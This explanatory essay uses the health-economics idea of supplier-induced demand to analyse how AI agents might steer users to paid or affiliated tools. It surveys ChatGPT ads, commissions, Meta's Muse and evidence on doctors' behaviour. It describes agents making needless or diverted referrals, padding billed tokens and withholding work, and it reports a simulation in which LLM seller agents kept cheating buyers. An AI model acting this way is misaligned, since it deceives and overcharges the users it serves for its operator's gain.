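# Supplier-induced demand as a model for AI agents that steer users to paid tools

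## What is supplier-induced demand, and how could it describe an AI agent?

Supplier-induced demand is demand that a better-informed seller creates by advising a buyer to take more service, or more expensive service, than the buyer would choose with the same information. The standard example in health economics is a doctor who earns money from a test and also tells the patient whether to have it. Johnson (2014), in *Physician-Induced Demand*, traces the concept to work by Evans in 1974, and economists have argued since then about how common it is. AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out tasks for a user by calling other software, may put users in a similar position. The agent works out what a task requires, and the company behind it may earn money from some of the ways of doing it.

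Suppose a user gives an agent a 200-page PDF and asks for a plain-text version and a two-page summary. The agent can do both jobs itself, or it can call a paid conversion service, which charges the user $4 and passes $1 of that to the operator, the company that runs the agent and sets its instructions and commercial terms. The agent calls the service and returns a good summary. The user has no complaint, and no way of knowing that the $4 bought nothing the agent couldn't have done itself. Although these prices are invented, the commercial pressure is real. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* that OpenAI has begun to put advertisements into ChatGPT.

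### Why the buyer cannot tell

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge them. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, an experimental paper by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, gives the examples of clothes, which a buyer can inspect before paying, and wine, which a buyer can judge after drinking it. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Darby and Karni (1973) added credence goods, typically repairs, where the buyer cannot tell even afterwards whether the purchase was needed.

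Karni returned to the argument nearly fifty years later in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020), which names two ingredients. First, the seller knows what the buyer needs and the buyer does not. Second, it is cheaper for one party to diagnose the problem and do the work than to split the two. The buyer can then judge whether the service was sufficient, but not whether it was necessary. Both ingredients are present in the document example. The user does not know what the file requires, and an agent that has read the file closely enough to find out has already done a good part of the job.

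Over many visits, a customer can weed out mechanics who fail to fix cars, but not those who do more work than needed. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) gives the example of a car that needs only an adjustment to the motor. If the mechanic replaces the whole engine instead, the car runs just as it would have after the adjustment. The driver can tell only whether the fault is still there.

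In principle, prices can remove a seller's reason to lie. Suppose a small repair costs the seller 2 and a large one 6. If the seller posts prices of 3 and 7, the profit is 1 either way. If the posted prices are 3 and 9, the large repair earns a profit of 3, so the seller gains by telling every customer they need one. Dulleck and Kerschbamer showed that competition pushes sellers towards equal mark-ups if buyers can see which repair they received, if buyers are alike in their risks and in what a repair is worth to them, and if nobody leaves after the diagnosis. (A legal duty to fix the problem can replace the first condition, in which case sellers tend towards a single price for all repairs.) These conditions are demanding. In Chiu and Karni's model, customers differ in how much a second opinion costs them, and there is no equilibrium without fraud.

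A commission is designed to make the mark-ups unequal. The operator earns $1 if the agent calls the conversion service and nothing extra if the agent does the work itself. The user sees the $4 price but not the $1 commission. To work out the operator's incentive from the price, the user would have to know both the commission and what the agent's own work costs the operator.

Having another AI agent make the purchase may not solve this. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated markets with four selling agents, four buying agents and the repair costs above. All the agents ran on GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model since superseded. Buyers considered price levels but not mark-ups. Over 16 rounds, sellers cut their prices and most buyers entered the market, but sellers kept cheating unless their instructions included some concern for buyers' payoffs.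 Letting buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds had small and inconsistent effects. A stylised game with one model is weak evidence about real markets, but it gives some reason to doubt that a capable enough buyer will detect a seller's cheating.

### Good advice also raises demand

A doctor who sends a patient with a suspicious mole for a biopsy raises the demand for biopsies, but this is good advice, so the definition of induced demand has to exclude it. A doctor induces demand by influencing it "against the physician's interpretation of the best interests of the patient", in the wording Johnson takes from McGuire (2000), *Physician agency*. Johnson adds that moving a patient's demand towards what is best for that patient is part of a doctor's job. Treatment can also vary between patients, or between doctors of different skill, without induced demand.

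McGuire's definition depends on what the doctor believes, so a doctor who sincerely overrates a test does not induce demand, however many needless tests follow. *Comparison of health care utilization among patients affiliated and not affiliated*, a study of patients in China, defines overuse as care that patients would not need, or would refuse, if they were fully informed. This standard is more practical for AI agents because nobody has to establish what a model believes about a user's interests. It also applies when an agent with standing permission to spend small sums calls a paid tool without trying to persuade the user of anything, since one can still ask whether an informed user would have paid. That case fits awkwardly in McGuire's framework, which reserves the term "supplier-induced demand" for actions that change what the patient wants and treats simply setting the quantity of care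 as a separate mechanism.

Treatment driven by a financial motive can also benefit patients. *Physician agency and patient survival* examines a change in the fees paid by Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. The change led doctors to give more chemotherapy, which lengthened the median life expectancy of lung cancer patients by about 18%. The Incidental Economist's *Physician behavior and demand inducement* explains that doctors may also oversupply care without a financial motive, because they cannot work out from a short visit what a fully informed patient would choose.

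Likewise, if the PDF's pages are crooked scans that the agent reads badly, the advice to call the paid service is good even though the operator earns $1 from it. An agent whose operator earns no commission might still call tools it does not need.

### Four ways to fail the user

A referral is a decision by an adviser, whether doctor or agent, to send a case or task to a particular service. When the adviser's side has money at stake, the user can lose out through an unnecessary referral, a diverted referral, overcharging or withheld work.

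An unnecessary referral is one for something the user did not need, or that the agent could have done as well itself at no extra cost. A medical example is a dentist recommending a filling for a sound tooth. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, report a field experiment in which one patient who needed no treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended treatment. The document example is the agent's version. Wu and colleagues include the same situation in their list of conflicts between user and company, where a user asks a model to solve a task and the model recommends a sponsor's service instead. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the test on other models, with paid study tools as the sponsors and a maths problem that needed no such tool.

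A diverted referral meets a real need but sends the person to an affiliated service, one that earns money for the adviser's side, when a better or cheaper one was available. For example, a doctor sends a patient who needs a scan to an imaging centre that the doctor partly owns, although the hospital next door would do the scan for less. Wu and colleagues built their main experiment on this pattern. A user wants a flight, and the model can recommend a cheap one or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price.

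Overcharging inflates the bill without changing the service, as when a doctor sees a patient for ten minutes and bills for thirty. AI providers commonly charge by the token, a fragment of text that may be a whole word or a few letters, and the user cannot check the count. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, give the example of the word "Damascus", which a model might produce as two tokens and a provider could report as four without changing the text. Many models also generate long reasoning that the user pays for but never sees. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) describes one benchmark run that cost $66,772, more than 60% of it for hidden reasoning. Overstating the hidden part by 30% would have added over $12,000. Both papers show that providers have an incentive and an opportunity to overcharge,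 but not that any provider does so.

In withholding, by contrast, the adviser does less than it could. According to the studies Johnson reviews, doctors paid a fixed sum per patient spend less time with patients and provide less care to each. An operator that charges a flat monthly subscription has a comparable reason to economise, because it pays for the computing power the agent uses to read each page. Its agent might skim 40 pages of the PDF and summarise only those. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) models a profit-maximising operator that chooses which underlying model to call and how much effort to put into checking the answer. Leaving work undone counts as withholding if the user simply gets less, but as an unnecessary referral if the agent leaves it so that the paid service can do it.

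Strictly, supplier-induced demand covers unnecessary referrals. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer treat the term as another name for overtreatment, where a customer who needs something simple receives something elaborate. A diverted referral counts only when the user ends up with a more expensive service than an informed user would pick. If the affiliated service costs the same but is worse, the adviser has misdirected demand without adding to it. Overcharging doesn't count, because the buyer asks for nothing extra. Withholding is harder to classify. McGuire's wording doesn't specify whether demand rises or falls, so it would include a doctor who talks a patient out of a useful test, but the term ordinarily means too much care.

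How a seller is paid affects which failure to expect. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that a mechanic who can bill for an expensive repair without doing it has no reason to do it, so overtreatment is mainly a concern when the customer can verify that the work was done. A commission from an outside company has a similar effect, because the conversion service pays the operator only for calls that take place. The operator therefore gains from real but needless calls. An operator that bills by the token gains from padded output instead.

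### Matching the two settings

| In medicine | With an AI agent | In the document example |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | User | The person with the PDF |
| Doctor | Agent | The program that decides how to convert the file |
| Clinic owner | Operator | The company that receives the $1 |
| Test or treatment | Tool call | The $4 conversion |
| Insurer | Whoever pays | The user, or an employer that covers the account |

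In economics, an "agent" is anyone who acts on behalf of somebody else, the "principal", so the doctor is the patient's agent. *The Australian mental health system*, an economic overview, describes a perfect agent as one that follows the principal's preferences when the two sides' interests conflict, and an imperfect agent as one that puts its own interests first. Supplier-induced demand is a failure of agency in this older, economic sense.

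A doctor often owns the clinic and so has a direct financial incentive. An AI agent receives no share of the commission, so the operator's interest has to influence it through training or instructions. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, that influence was a suggestion in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. An agent's conflict of interest may therefore be easier to control than a doctor's. When Erlei and Meub told their selling agents to care about fairness or about everyone's total payoff, cheating almost disappeared. But the operator who writes an agent's instructions also earns the commission.

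The last row of the table is the loosest match. An insurer sees thousands of bills and can compare one doctor with another, while a user who pays per task sees a single charge of $4.

### A hypothesis and a way to test it

An AI agent may treat its user the way a doctor with a financial stake in a scanner treats a patient, but this hypothesis needs testing. The similarity between their roles shows only that the agent has the opportunity to do so. For the comparison to hold, agents would have to send more work to affiliated services when their operators gain from it than when the operators do not, on the same tasks. This difference, the excess referral rate, could be zero, for instance because training has made a model favour users whatever the operator suggests. Evidence about doctors cannot establish whether agents behave this way.

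Outside a laboratory, researchers cannot observe the same month both with and without a commission. They can instead use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in an unaffected group from the change in an affected group over the same period. Suppose operator A starts earning a commission in March, and the share of document tasks its agent sends to the paid service rises from 10% to 25%. At operator B, which earns no commission, the share rises from 10% to 14%. The estimated effect of the commission is 15 minus 4, or 11 percentage points, assuming A's share would also have risen by 4 points without the commission.

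That proviso is the main difficulty. Johnson raises it against a well-known study by Rice, who compared Denver, where Medicare lowered doctors' fees in 1976, with the surrounding areas, where it raised them. Services grew faster in Denver, but the data covered too few years to show whether trends in the two areas were already diverging. Researchers would face a similar problem if an operator introduced a commission in the same month as a much better conversion tool.

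## How do AI companies earn money from where an agent sends a task?

An AI agent's operator can gain from a referral in four ways. A seller may pay the operator for placement or pay a commission on a completed purchase. The operator may own the service it refers users to, or it may charge by how much work the agent does. By December 2026, AI companies were already selling placement and billing by usage. Commissions were at an earlier stage. OpenAI had tried one and withdrawn it, and Meta had announced one for its agent, Muse.

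| How the operator gains | When it earns | With the 200-page PDF |
|---|---|---|
| Paid placement | When the user sees or clicks a sponsored link | The conversion service pays to appear beneath the agent's answer |
| Commission | When the user completes a purchase | The service passes on $1 of its $4 price |
| Ownership | When the user pays the operator's own service | The operator runs the service and keeps the $4, less its costs |
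| Usage billing | While the agent works | The agent takes a slow route and bills for every token |

### Advertising in ChatGPT

ChatGPT has carried advertisements since early 2026. When OpenAI announced them in January, Fortune (2026) reported that they would appear at the bottom of answers for US users of the free version and Go, an $8-a-month plan. Subscribers to more expensive plans saw none at launch, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT ads debut as agencies test influence over clicks*. By May, OpenAI had opened a self-serve system for smaller advertisers. The company aimed for $2.5 billion in advertising revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026).

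OpenAI has changed how it charges advertisers. PPC Land put the opening price at $60 per thousand views, so an ad earned OpenAI 6 cents each time it appeared, whatever the user did next. The newsletter aiadeconomy, in *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions*, reports that OpenAI later added bidding by the click and tools that let advertisers track whether an ad led to a sale. Under per-click pricing, OpenAI earns money only if the user goes to the advertiser, which is much closer to a payment for a referral.

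Ads can also reach people who have not yet decided to buy anything. An OpenAI executive estimated that about 20% of users' questions have direct commercial intent, AdExchanger reports. The executive added that other questions, such as when to take the family to the Alps, can predict a purchase. Someone who asks that wants advice, and relies on the answer much as a patient relies on a doctor's advice.

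OpenAI's safeguard is to keep ads separate from answers. Users can see that sponsored links appear below the response, but they cannot check whether ads influence what the response says.

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI announced a test of Sponsored Agents in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks an ad can start a conversation with an agent that the advertiser sponsors. The user can describe what matters to them, ask questions and follow a link to the business's website. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*, reports that OpenAI labels the conversation and calls it "distinct from ChatGPT's independent answers". The test covers selected US advertisers, and Schwartz reports no price for the conversations. The Korean news report *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* (최, 2026) adds that OpenAI is introducing a feature that adapts an ad's wording to the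 user's conversation.

A Sponsored Agent resembles a drug company's sales representative more than a doctor, because a user who reads the label knows whose interests it serves. The comparison with a doctor who has a conflict of interest applies to ChatGPT's ordinary answers, which OpenAI presents as independent. If the advertising business influenced those answers, the user would see no label disclosing it.

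Brands can also pay to influence an AI system's answers without paying its operator. IPA's *The AI platform updates agencies need on their radar* describes articles that TIME magazine produces for AI systems to read, some of which contain information brands have paid to include. TIME labels this material as sponsored, but the label can disappear when a model condenses several sources into one recommendation. Perplexity, an AI search company, has reportedly blocked the sponsored material. A rule that covered only operators' income would miss these payments to publishers.

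Google's position on ads differs between its products. Fortune reported that two days before OpenAI's announcement, Google insisted it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app. That same month, Google began letting brands show offers within the shopping comparisons in AI Mode, its conversational search, according to Seer Interactive's *What Marketers Should Know About AI in the Ecommerce & Advertising Landscape* (2026).

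### Commissions on what agents buy

OpenAI first tried to earn commissions with Instant Checkout, which let US users buy from Etsy sellers without leaving the chat. OpenAI said in *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) that merchants would pay "a small fee" on completed purchases, but it did not publish the amount. eWeek's *You Can Now Pay for Stuff in ChatGPT* notes that OpenAI would refund the fee if the buyer returned the product. Mass Market Retailers later reported a rate of 4%.

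OpenAI promised that its fee on Instant Checkout sales would not influence product results. But in the same announcement, it said that when several merchants sold the same product, it ranked them partly by whether they had enabled Instant Checkout. If two shops sell the same shoes for $80 and only one has the feature, a 4% fee earns OpenAI $3.20 when that shop makes the sale and nothing when the other does. OpenAI said it counted the feature to improve the user's experience, and buying in a couple of taps is convenient. But the merchants that offered this convenience were also the ones that paid the fee, so an outsider could not tell whether convenience or revenue had put a shop first.

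The experiment ended for other reasons. OpenAI removed Instant Checkout on 4 March 2026, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. MediaPost quotes OpenAI as saying that the first version lacked flexibility and that merchants would use their own checkouts. Sales had also been poor. Walmart shoppers were a third as likely to buy inside ChatGPT as when ChatGPT sent them to Walmart's website, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026).

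OpenAI returned to purchases with Dots, personal agents that carry out continuing tasks. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published on 2 December 2026, OpenAI announced that it was extending them to the Plus plan worldwide. One of its examples is a dot that notices an increase in the user's internet bill and looks for a better deal. A commission from an internet provider would create an obvious conflict of interest in that task.

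For now, OpenAI does not appear to take a cut of the purchases its Dots agents make. *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue* (Owen, 2026) relays a CNBC report that the company is taking no cut of ChatGPT Wallet transactions "to start". Dots have been able to pay through the wallet since November, initially for US subscribers to the Pro plan (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). The user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan, according to *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026), which also reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. Approval protects users against purchases they did not want, but the approval screen shows only the option the agent chose.

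OpenAI also keeps wide discretion over which sellers users see. Its *Commerce policies*, updated in September 2026, allow it to remove a product listing or restrict a merchant "for any reason".

Meta launched its agent, Muse, in the US on 8 September. By late October, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up a Muse agent, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was over $200. Daily users rose from 2.1 million in early October to 5.2 million by the end of November, when Meta also launched Muse in the UK, according to *Will Muse and Dots change shopping as we know it?* (The Media Leader, 2026).

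Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts in October that the company plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. Osmonbekov does not report the rate. Whether the rate will vary between sellers also matters, because an operator that earns the same percentage from every seller has less reason to prefer one over another.

Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the launch announcement, promises that Muse asks before it makes a purchase, keeps a complete record of what it has done, and does not share conversations with Meta's advertising systems. The last promise restricts what Meta's advertising business can learn from Muse, but not what Muse recommends, and the announcement does not mention commissions or how Muse ranks products. Users could see from the record which shop Muse bought from, but they would see any commission only if Meta chose to list it.

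In *AI shopping assistants are cutting reviewers out of the sale*, the journalist Pachal (2026) tried to find out how Muse chooses by asking it for a robot vacuum cleaner. Muse suggested a couple of models, which he could buy inside the app or through links to Best Buy, Target and manufacturers' own shops. He followed several links and found no tracking specific to Muse. He concluded that any fee would presumably come from purchases inside the app, where he could not see it.

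Amazon was missing from Pachal's results, probably because it had blocked Muse from buying on its site. Anyone who counted Muse's referrals without knowing this might mistake Amazon's absence for steering by Meta.

In *Meta free-agent economics*, Neely (2026) predicts that Meta will fund Muse through sponsored recommendations and preferred merchants as well as a percentage of each sale. Meta has announced only the percentage.

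Other companies let users buy through AI without making the payment terms clear to them. Seer Interactive reports that Microsoft's Copilot supports direct checkout, but doesn't say whether Microsoft takes a fee. Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, a shared standard for purchases through AI systems, normally leaves payment to the merchant's own checkout, according to The Keyword. This gives an AI company less control over the sale, but the company could still charge for referring the buyer.

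### When the operator owns what it recommends

OpenAI's help for advertisers may be the closest existing match to a doctor who owns a scanner. A business can ask ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for office tasks, to create and manage its ads on ChatGPT. 최 reports that the system proposes text and images, analyses the results and recommends how to run the campaign. OpenAI therefore advises businesses on spending that goes to OpenAI. The advertiser can see what it spent and how many people clicked, but not how well a smaller budget would have worked.

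PPC Land quotes Anthony Higman's sarcastic response to an OpenAI executive's comments on advertising through prompts. Higman expects the AI to recommend default settings that drain advertisers' budgets. His suspicion is reasonable given the incentive, but he offers no measurements.

A seller can also own part of the company that gives the advice. Forrester reports that Amazon announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI in February 2026. A shopper who asks ChatGPT where to buy a kettle may not know that Amazon, one of the possible answers, has a large stake in OpenAI. The investment alone is not evidence that ChatGPT favours Amazon, but eWeek notes that both Amazon and Google have faced accusations of favouring their own products or preferred merchants in their search results.

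In *The Coasean Singularity*, a paper on markets for AI agents, the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues classify agents by who supplies them. A "bowling-shoe" agent comes from the platform where the purchase happens, just as bowling shoes come from the alley. It is easy to use and can draw on the platform's own data, but it may steer users towards what benefits the platform. A "bring-your-own" agent works for the user across competing platforms, and the economists expect it to follow the user's preferences more closely.

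Muse fits awkwardly into this division. To a retailer it is a bring-your-own agent, since it arrives with the user and can compare shops, but its operator plans to charge the shops. Even if an operator is independent of any one seller, it still has a conflict of interest if its income comes from sellers as a group, particularly when the user would do better to buy nothing.

### Billing by usage

AI companies charge for some usage by the minute instead of by the token. OpenAI charges developers $0.05 a minute for voice sessions with one of its models, so a twenty-minute conversation costs a dollar. The developer can see how long a session lasted, but may not know whether a better-designed model would have finished in half the time.

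In this case the developer is the operator, and OpenAI is its supplier. If the developer charges its customers a flat price, it makes more profit when conversations are short, while OpenAI earns more when they are long. If the developer passes OpenAI's charges on with a mark-up, both companies make more from long conversations, at the customer's expense.

Meta's Muse combines usage charges with free access. Zuckerberg said that consumers will pay nothing unless they want more tokens or more advanced models. An agent that used more tokens than a task needed would bring users to the paid level sooner, but it would also raise Meta's costs for users who never pay.

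Competition seems to restrain this kind of gain more than the others. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, its chief executive, Sam Altman, advertised one version as 54% more token-efficient on coding tasks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows*. Companies that run thousands of similar tasks can compare two suppliers' bills, which a user with a single task cannot do.

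### Why operators want this income

Agents are expensive to run, and most users do not pay for them. More than 100 million people had paid personal or business ChatGPT accounts in early December, according to *챗GPT 유료 구독자 1억 명 넘었지만…Dots 문자 대화는 프로 요금제 전용* (송, 2026). OpenAI says it has 1.2 billion weekly users, so roughly one in twelve pays. Meta expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, and Osmonbekov reports that its free cash flow was negative in the third quarter.

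Shahidi and colleagues give a more general reason why users may never pay for AI agents directly. Human agents often earn a percentage of the transaction because the best ones are scarce and the prospect of a large payment makes them work harder. Software is cheap to copy and does not work harder for a commission. Operators might still charge high prices if extra computing power kept improving the result, since someone buying a house would pay for more of it than someone buying a lamp. But the economists expect those improvements to diminish. The market would then look more like web search or social media, with agents that are free and carry advertising, or that come bundled with a phone or delivery service.

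Commissions could be worth far more than ads. Meta's rate is unknown, but at the 4% reported for Instant Checkout, a $200 purchase would bring in $8. OpenAI would have needed about 133 ad views at its launch price to earn the same. Zuckerberg said that Meta's apps already earn several hundred dollars a year from each American user, and that he expects Muse to earn more. At 4%, earning $300 a year from each user would require $7,500 of purchases per user, or about three $200 purchases a month.

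A uniform percentage commission gives the operator much more reason to steer people into buying through its app than to steer them toward slightly more expensive products. At 4%, moving a buyer from a $200 product to a $220 one earns the operator only 80 cents more. Persuading someone to make a $200 purchase they would otherwise have skipped or made elsewhere earns it the full $8. If commission rates differed between sellers, the operator would also have a reason to steer buyers toward sellers with higher rates.

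The sums are still small. 송 reports that payments through AI made up less than 1% of the total on Black Friday. But OpenAI may face the same choice as Meta before long. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), Altman told reporters to expect a mass-market product for billions of people someday. Few of those people are likely to pay $20 a month.

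### What could restrain steering

Shahidi and colleagues expect users to want agents that are faithful as well as capable. A platform that supplies its own agent may lose customers who doubt that the agent acts in their interest, and those customers can bring another agent instead. Shahidi and colleagues also expect users to look for reliable information about performance, including benchmarks, although users will have reason to worry that companies game the benchmarks. The argument is theoretical, and the paper discloses that one of its five authors works for Amazon.

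Its weak point is that users become distrustful only over things they notice. They will notice a wrong size or a late delivery, but seldom an unnecessary purchase. Competition may make matters worse. Neely argues that an agent funded by transactions will undercut any subscription, because users compare the prices they can see. A subscription agent that never steers users would have to persuade them to pay $20 a month for a benefit they cannot observe.

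Sellers have more information because they know what fee they pay and how many sales it brings. Some are already resisting, and they can refuse to take part, as Amazon did with Muse. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, acknowledged that adoption would probably be uneven among businesses that fear losing their relationships with customers. But sellers object to high fees and lost customers, not to unnecessary purchases, from which they profit too. And when a large shop blocks an agent, the user has fewer options, as happened to Pachal.

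## Do doctors create demand for their own services?

Economists have repeatedly found that doctors change how they treat patients when their pay changes. A response to pay does not prove induced demand, however, and economists have spent decades looking for tests that distinguish the two.

The debate began in 1959, when Milton Roemer, a US health researcher, and a colleague reported that places with more hospital beds per person also had more days of hospital care per person. Roemer's law holds that in an insured population, a bed built is a bed filled. It helped justify US laws that require hospitals to seek permission before they expand. But the correlation could also arise because places with sicker people need more beds.

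Evans's 1974 paper applied the argument about hospital beds to doctors. In most markets, when more sellers enter, prices fall and buyers buy more. But if doctors can induce demand, those who face new competitors can advise each patient to have more treatment. Demand then rises, so fees need not fall.

### The standard model

McGuire and Pauly (1991) built a model that many later researchers have adapted. A doctor in this model values income and leisure, and dislikes persuading patients to have care they do not need. Hirth and Chernew (1999), in *The Physician Labor Market in a Managed Care-Dominated Environment*, write it in this form:

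U = U(π, L, I)

π = m × n × X(I)

L = 24 − t × n × X(I)

U is the doctor's utility, or satisfaction. It rises with π, the profit from the practice, and with L, the hours of leisure left in the day. It falls with I, the effort the doctor puts into inducing demand. X(I) is the number of services each patient receives, which rises with I. The doctor has n patients, a number McGuire and Pauly treat as fixed. Each service takes the doctor t hours and earns a margin of m, which is the fee minus costs such as supplies.

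The doctor induces demand until the gain from inducing a little more no longer outweighs the discomfort. Let a be the value the doctor places on one more dollar, and b the value of one more hour of leisure. Leaving discomfort aside, one more service that earns m dollars and takes t hours is worth a × m − b × t. A fee cut lowers m, which has two opposing effects. Inducing demand pays less, so the doctor has less reason to do it (the substitution effect). But the doctor is also poorer, so a rises, which gives the doctor more reason to do it (the income effect).

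Suppose the cut lowers the margin from $100 to $90. If the number of services stays the same, the doctor's income falls by 10%. Inducing more demand becomes more attractive only if the doctor values an extra dollar over 11% more than before, since 0.9 × 1.11 is about 1. If the value of a dollar rises by less than that, volume falls.

McGuire and Pauly's model includes two extreme cases. In the first, a doctor values each extra dollar equally and so has no income effect. This doctor maximises profit, allowing for lost leisure and discomfort, and responds to a fee cut by providing less. In the second, a doctor has a target income and badly wants to reach it, but cares little about exceeding it. If this doctor sold 100 services a month at a margin of $100, the cut to $90 would lead to about 111 services, enough to restore the original $10,000. McGuire concluded in his 2000 review that the evidence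 rejects the target-income hypothesis but supports motives other than profit.

An AI agent's operator is probably closer to the profit-maximising extreme. If so, a higher commission should lead to more referrals, but a fall in subscription income should not, because the operator would already be making every profitable referral. An operator that badly needs cash might act more like the doctor with a target income.

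Hirth and Chernew add a limit to the model by letting n fall as I rises, because patients leave doctors whom they suspect of overtreating them. Beyond some point, inducing more demand loses a doctor more business than it gains. They use this limit to explain why US doctors' incomes held steady or rose until the 1990s, even though membership of health maintenance organisations (HMOs) grew from under 3 million in 1970 to over 46 million by early 1995. HMOs are insurers that restrict which doctors their members see and often pay those doctors a salary or a fixed sum per patient. Hirth and Chernew argue that doctors outside HMOs could make up for the first lost patients by treating the rest more intensively, but could not do so indefinitely. The argument is theoretical, and the limit works only if patients can recognise overtreatment.

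### Counting surgeons

Early researchers tested whether places with more doctors had more treatment. Fuchs (1978), in *The Supply of Surgeons and the Demand for Operations*, compared 22 areas covering the United States in 1963 and 1970. Surgeons may move to where people need surgery, which would produce the same correlation even if surgeons created no demand. To get around this, Fuchs predicted how many surgeons each area would have from features that make a place attractive to them, such as city life and high spending on hotels. He then checked whether areas predicted to have more surgeons had more operations.

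An area with 10% more surgeons had about 3% more operations, and the extra operations tended to be types that doctors rated as less urgent. Fees also seemed to be higher where there were more surgeons, the opposite of what competition should produce, but that estimate was imprecise.

Fuchs also considered unmet need. If patients are already waiting for operations, a new surgeon raises the number of operations without persuading anyone to have one. He thought this unlikely, because the average surgeon performed 150 to 200 operations a year and surgeons regarded 400 to 500 as a full workload. Having more doctors also shortens journeys and waits, which can raise demand much as a price cut would. Fuchs argued that this matters less for a hospital operation than for a routine visit, because saving a few hours is minor compared with the time and worry that surgery involves.

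Sixteen years later, *Physician-Induced Demand for Childbirths* (Dranove and Wehner, 1994) applied this kind of analysis to the number of babies born, which doctors can hardly influence. It produced the implausible result that obstetricians create demand for childbirths.

Dranove and Wehner give two likely reasons for this absurd result. One is that the first step had not isolated differences in the supply of doctors that were unrelated to demand. For example, young families may like the same cities that obstetricians do. The other is that patients travel. If women from the countryside give birth in a city with many obstetricians, and researchers count those births as the city's own, the obstetricians will appear to have caused them.

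Fuchs had partly anticipated the second problem. He estimated that people outside metropolitan areas had about 30% of their operations in cities, so he counted operations by where patients lived and tested whether surgeons in nearby cities affected the results. The first problem is harder to answer. Gruber and Owings (1994), in *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Section Delivery*, note that wealthier or more urban areas may differ in how much of a bill insurance covers. Generous insurance could attract surgeons and also make patients more willing to have operations. Fuchs's 3% could therefore be partly or wholly an artefact, and he called for better data on prices. Johnson reports that a later study by Cromwell and Mitchell, which used more data and smaller areas, found an increase of only 1.3% in elective surgery.

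### Fewer births, more caesareans

A better test needed an event that reduced doctors' incomes without changing what their patients needed. Johnson explains that even if patients know as much as their doctor, the doctor may favour whatever pays best, for instance by offering one treatment on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. But a profit-maximising doctor with informed patients has no reason to provide more care because income has fallen, so more care after a loss of income points to inducement. The test can still miss inducement, because a doctor with no income effect may induce as much demand before the loss as after it.

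Gruber and Owings studied how obstetricians responded to the falling US birth rate. Between 1970 and 1982, births per head of population fell by 13.5%, leaving obstetricians with fewer deliveries. A caesarean paid them more than a vaginal birth and often took less of their time. In 1989, when good national figures were available, they charged $2,053 for a caesarean and $1,492 for a vaginal delivery. The caesarean rate was 5.5% in 1970 and more than tripled by 1982.

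Gruber and Owings used differences between states because two national trends moving in opposite directions prove little. Using records of over 250,000 births, they tested whether caesareans rose fastest in the states where fertility fell most. They compared each state with itself over time, so lasting differences between states, such as a local preference for surgery, could not produce the result. They also adjusted for the national rise in caesareans and for the mother's age.

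A 10% fall in fertility was associated with a rise of 0.97 percentage points in the caesarean rate. Obstetricians earned roughly half their income from obstetrics, so a 10% fall in births would have cost them about 5% of their income, and the extra caesareans recovered only about 0.5%. Falling fertility accounted for 16% of the growth in first-time caesareans over the period. The figure rises to 32% if the growing number of obstetricians is also counted as a shock to income, but Gruber and Owings trust this estimate less because doctors choose where to work.

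To test whether the remaining births were riskier, Gruber and Owings added measures of birth weight and newborn deaths, and the effect of falling fertility on caesarean rates hardly changed. They also found that doctors diagnosed fetal distress more often as fertility fell, which could mean that births were riskier or that doctors were recording reasons for operations they wanted to perform. The differences by insurance status fit a financial motive better. A 10% fall in fertility raised the caesarean rate by 1.15 points among privately insured women and by 0.65 points among uninsured women, whose bills often went unpaid, though this difference was statistically clear only in some versions of the analysis.

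US fertility fell by another 10% between 1989 and 1996, but caesareans also fell, by about 13%. HMOs and similar insurers were expanding rapidly in those years and removing the financial reward for surgery, which may have outweighed doctors' incentive to perform more caesareans as births fell.

### When fees change

Evidence from changes in the fees that public insurers pay is mixed. Johnson reports that Rice's Denver study, which was limited by its short time span, linked a 10% cut in Medicare fees to 6.1% more medical services and 2.7% more surgery.

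Yip (1998) provides a stronger test. In 1990 Medicare cut its fees for procedures that it considered overpriced, and thoracic surgeons, who operate on the chest, lost a lot of income. According to Johnson, they increased the number of procedures they performed on both Medicare and privately insured patients, and on average recovered 70% of the income they had lost. The increase among private patients could be substitution, since those patients had become relatively more profitable. But the surgeons also performed more of the Medicare procedures whose fees had fallen, and within the standard model only the income effect can explain that. The surgeons who lost the most income increased their volume the most.

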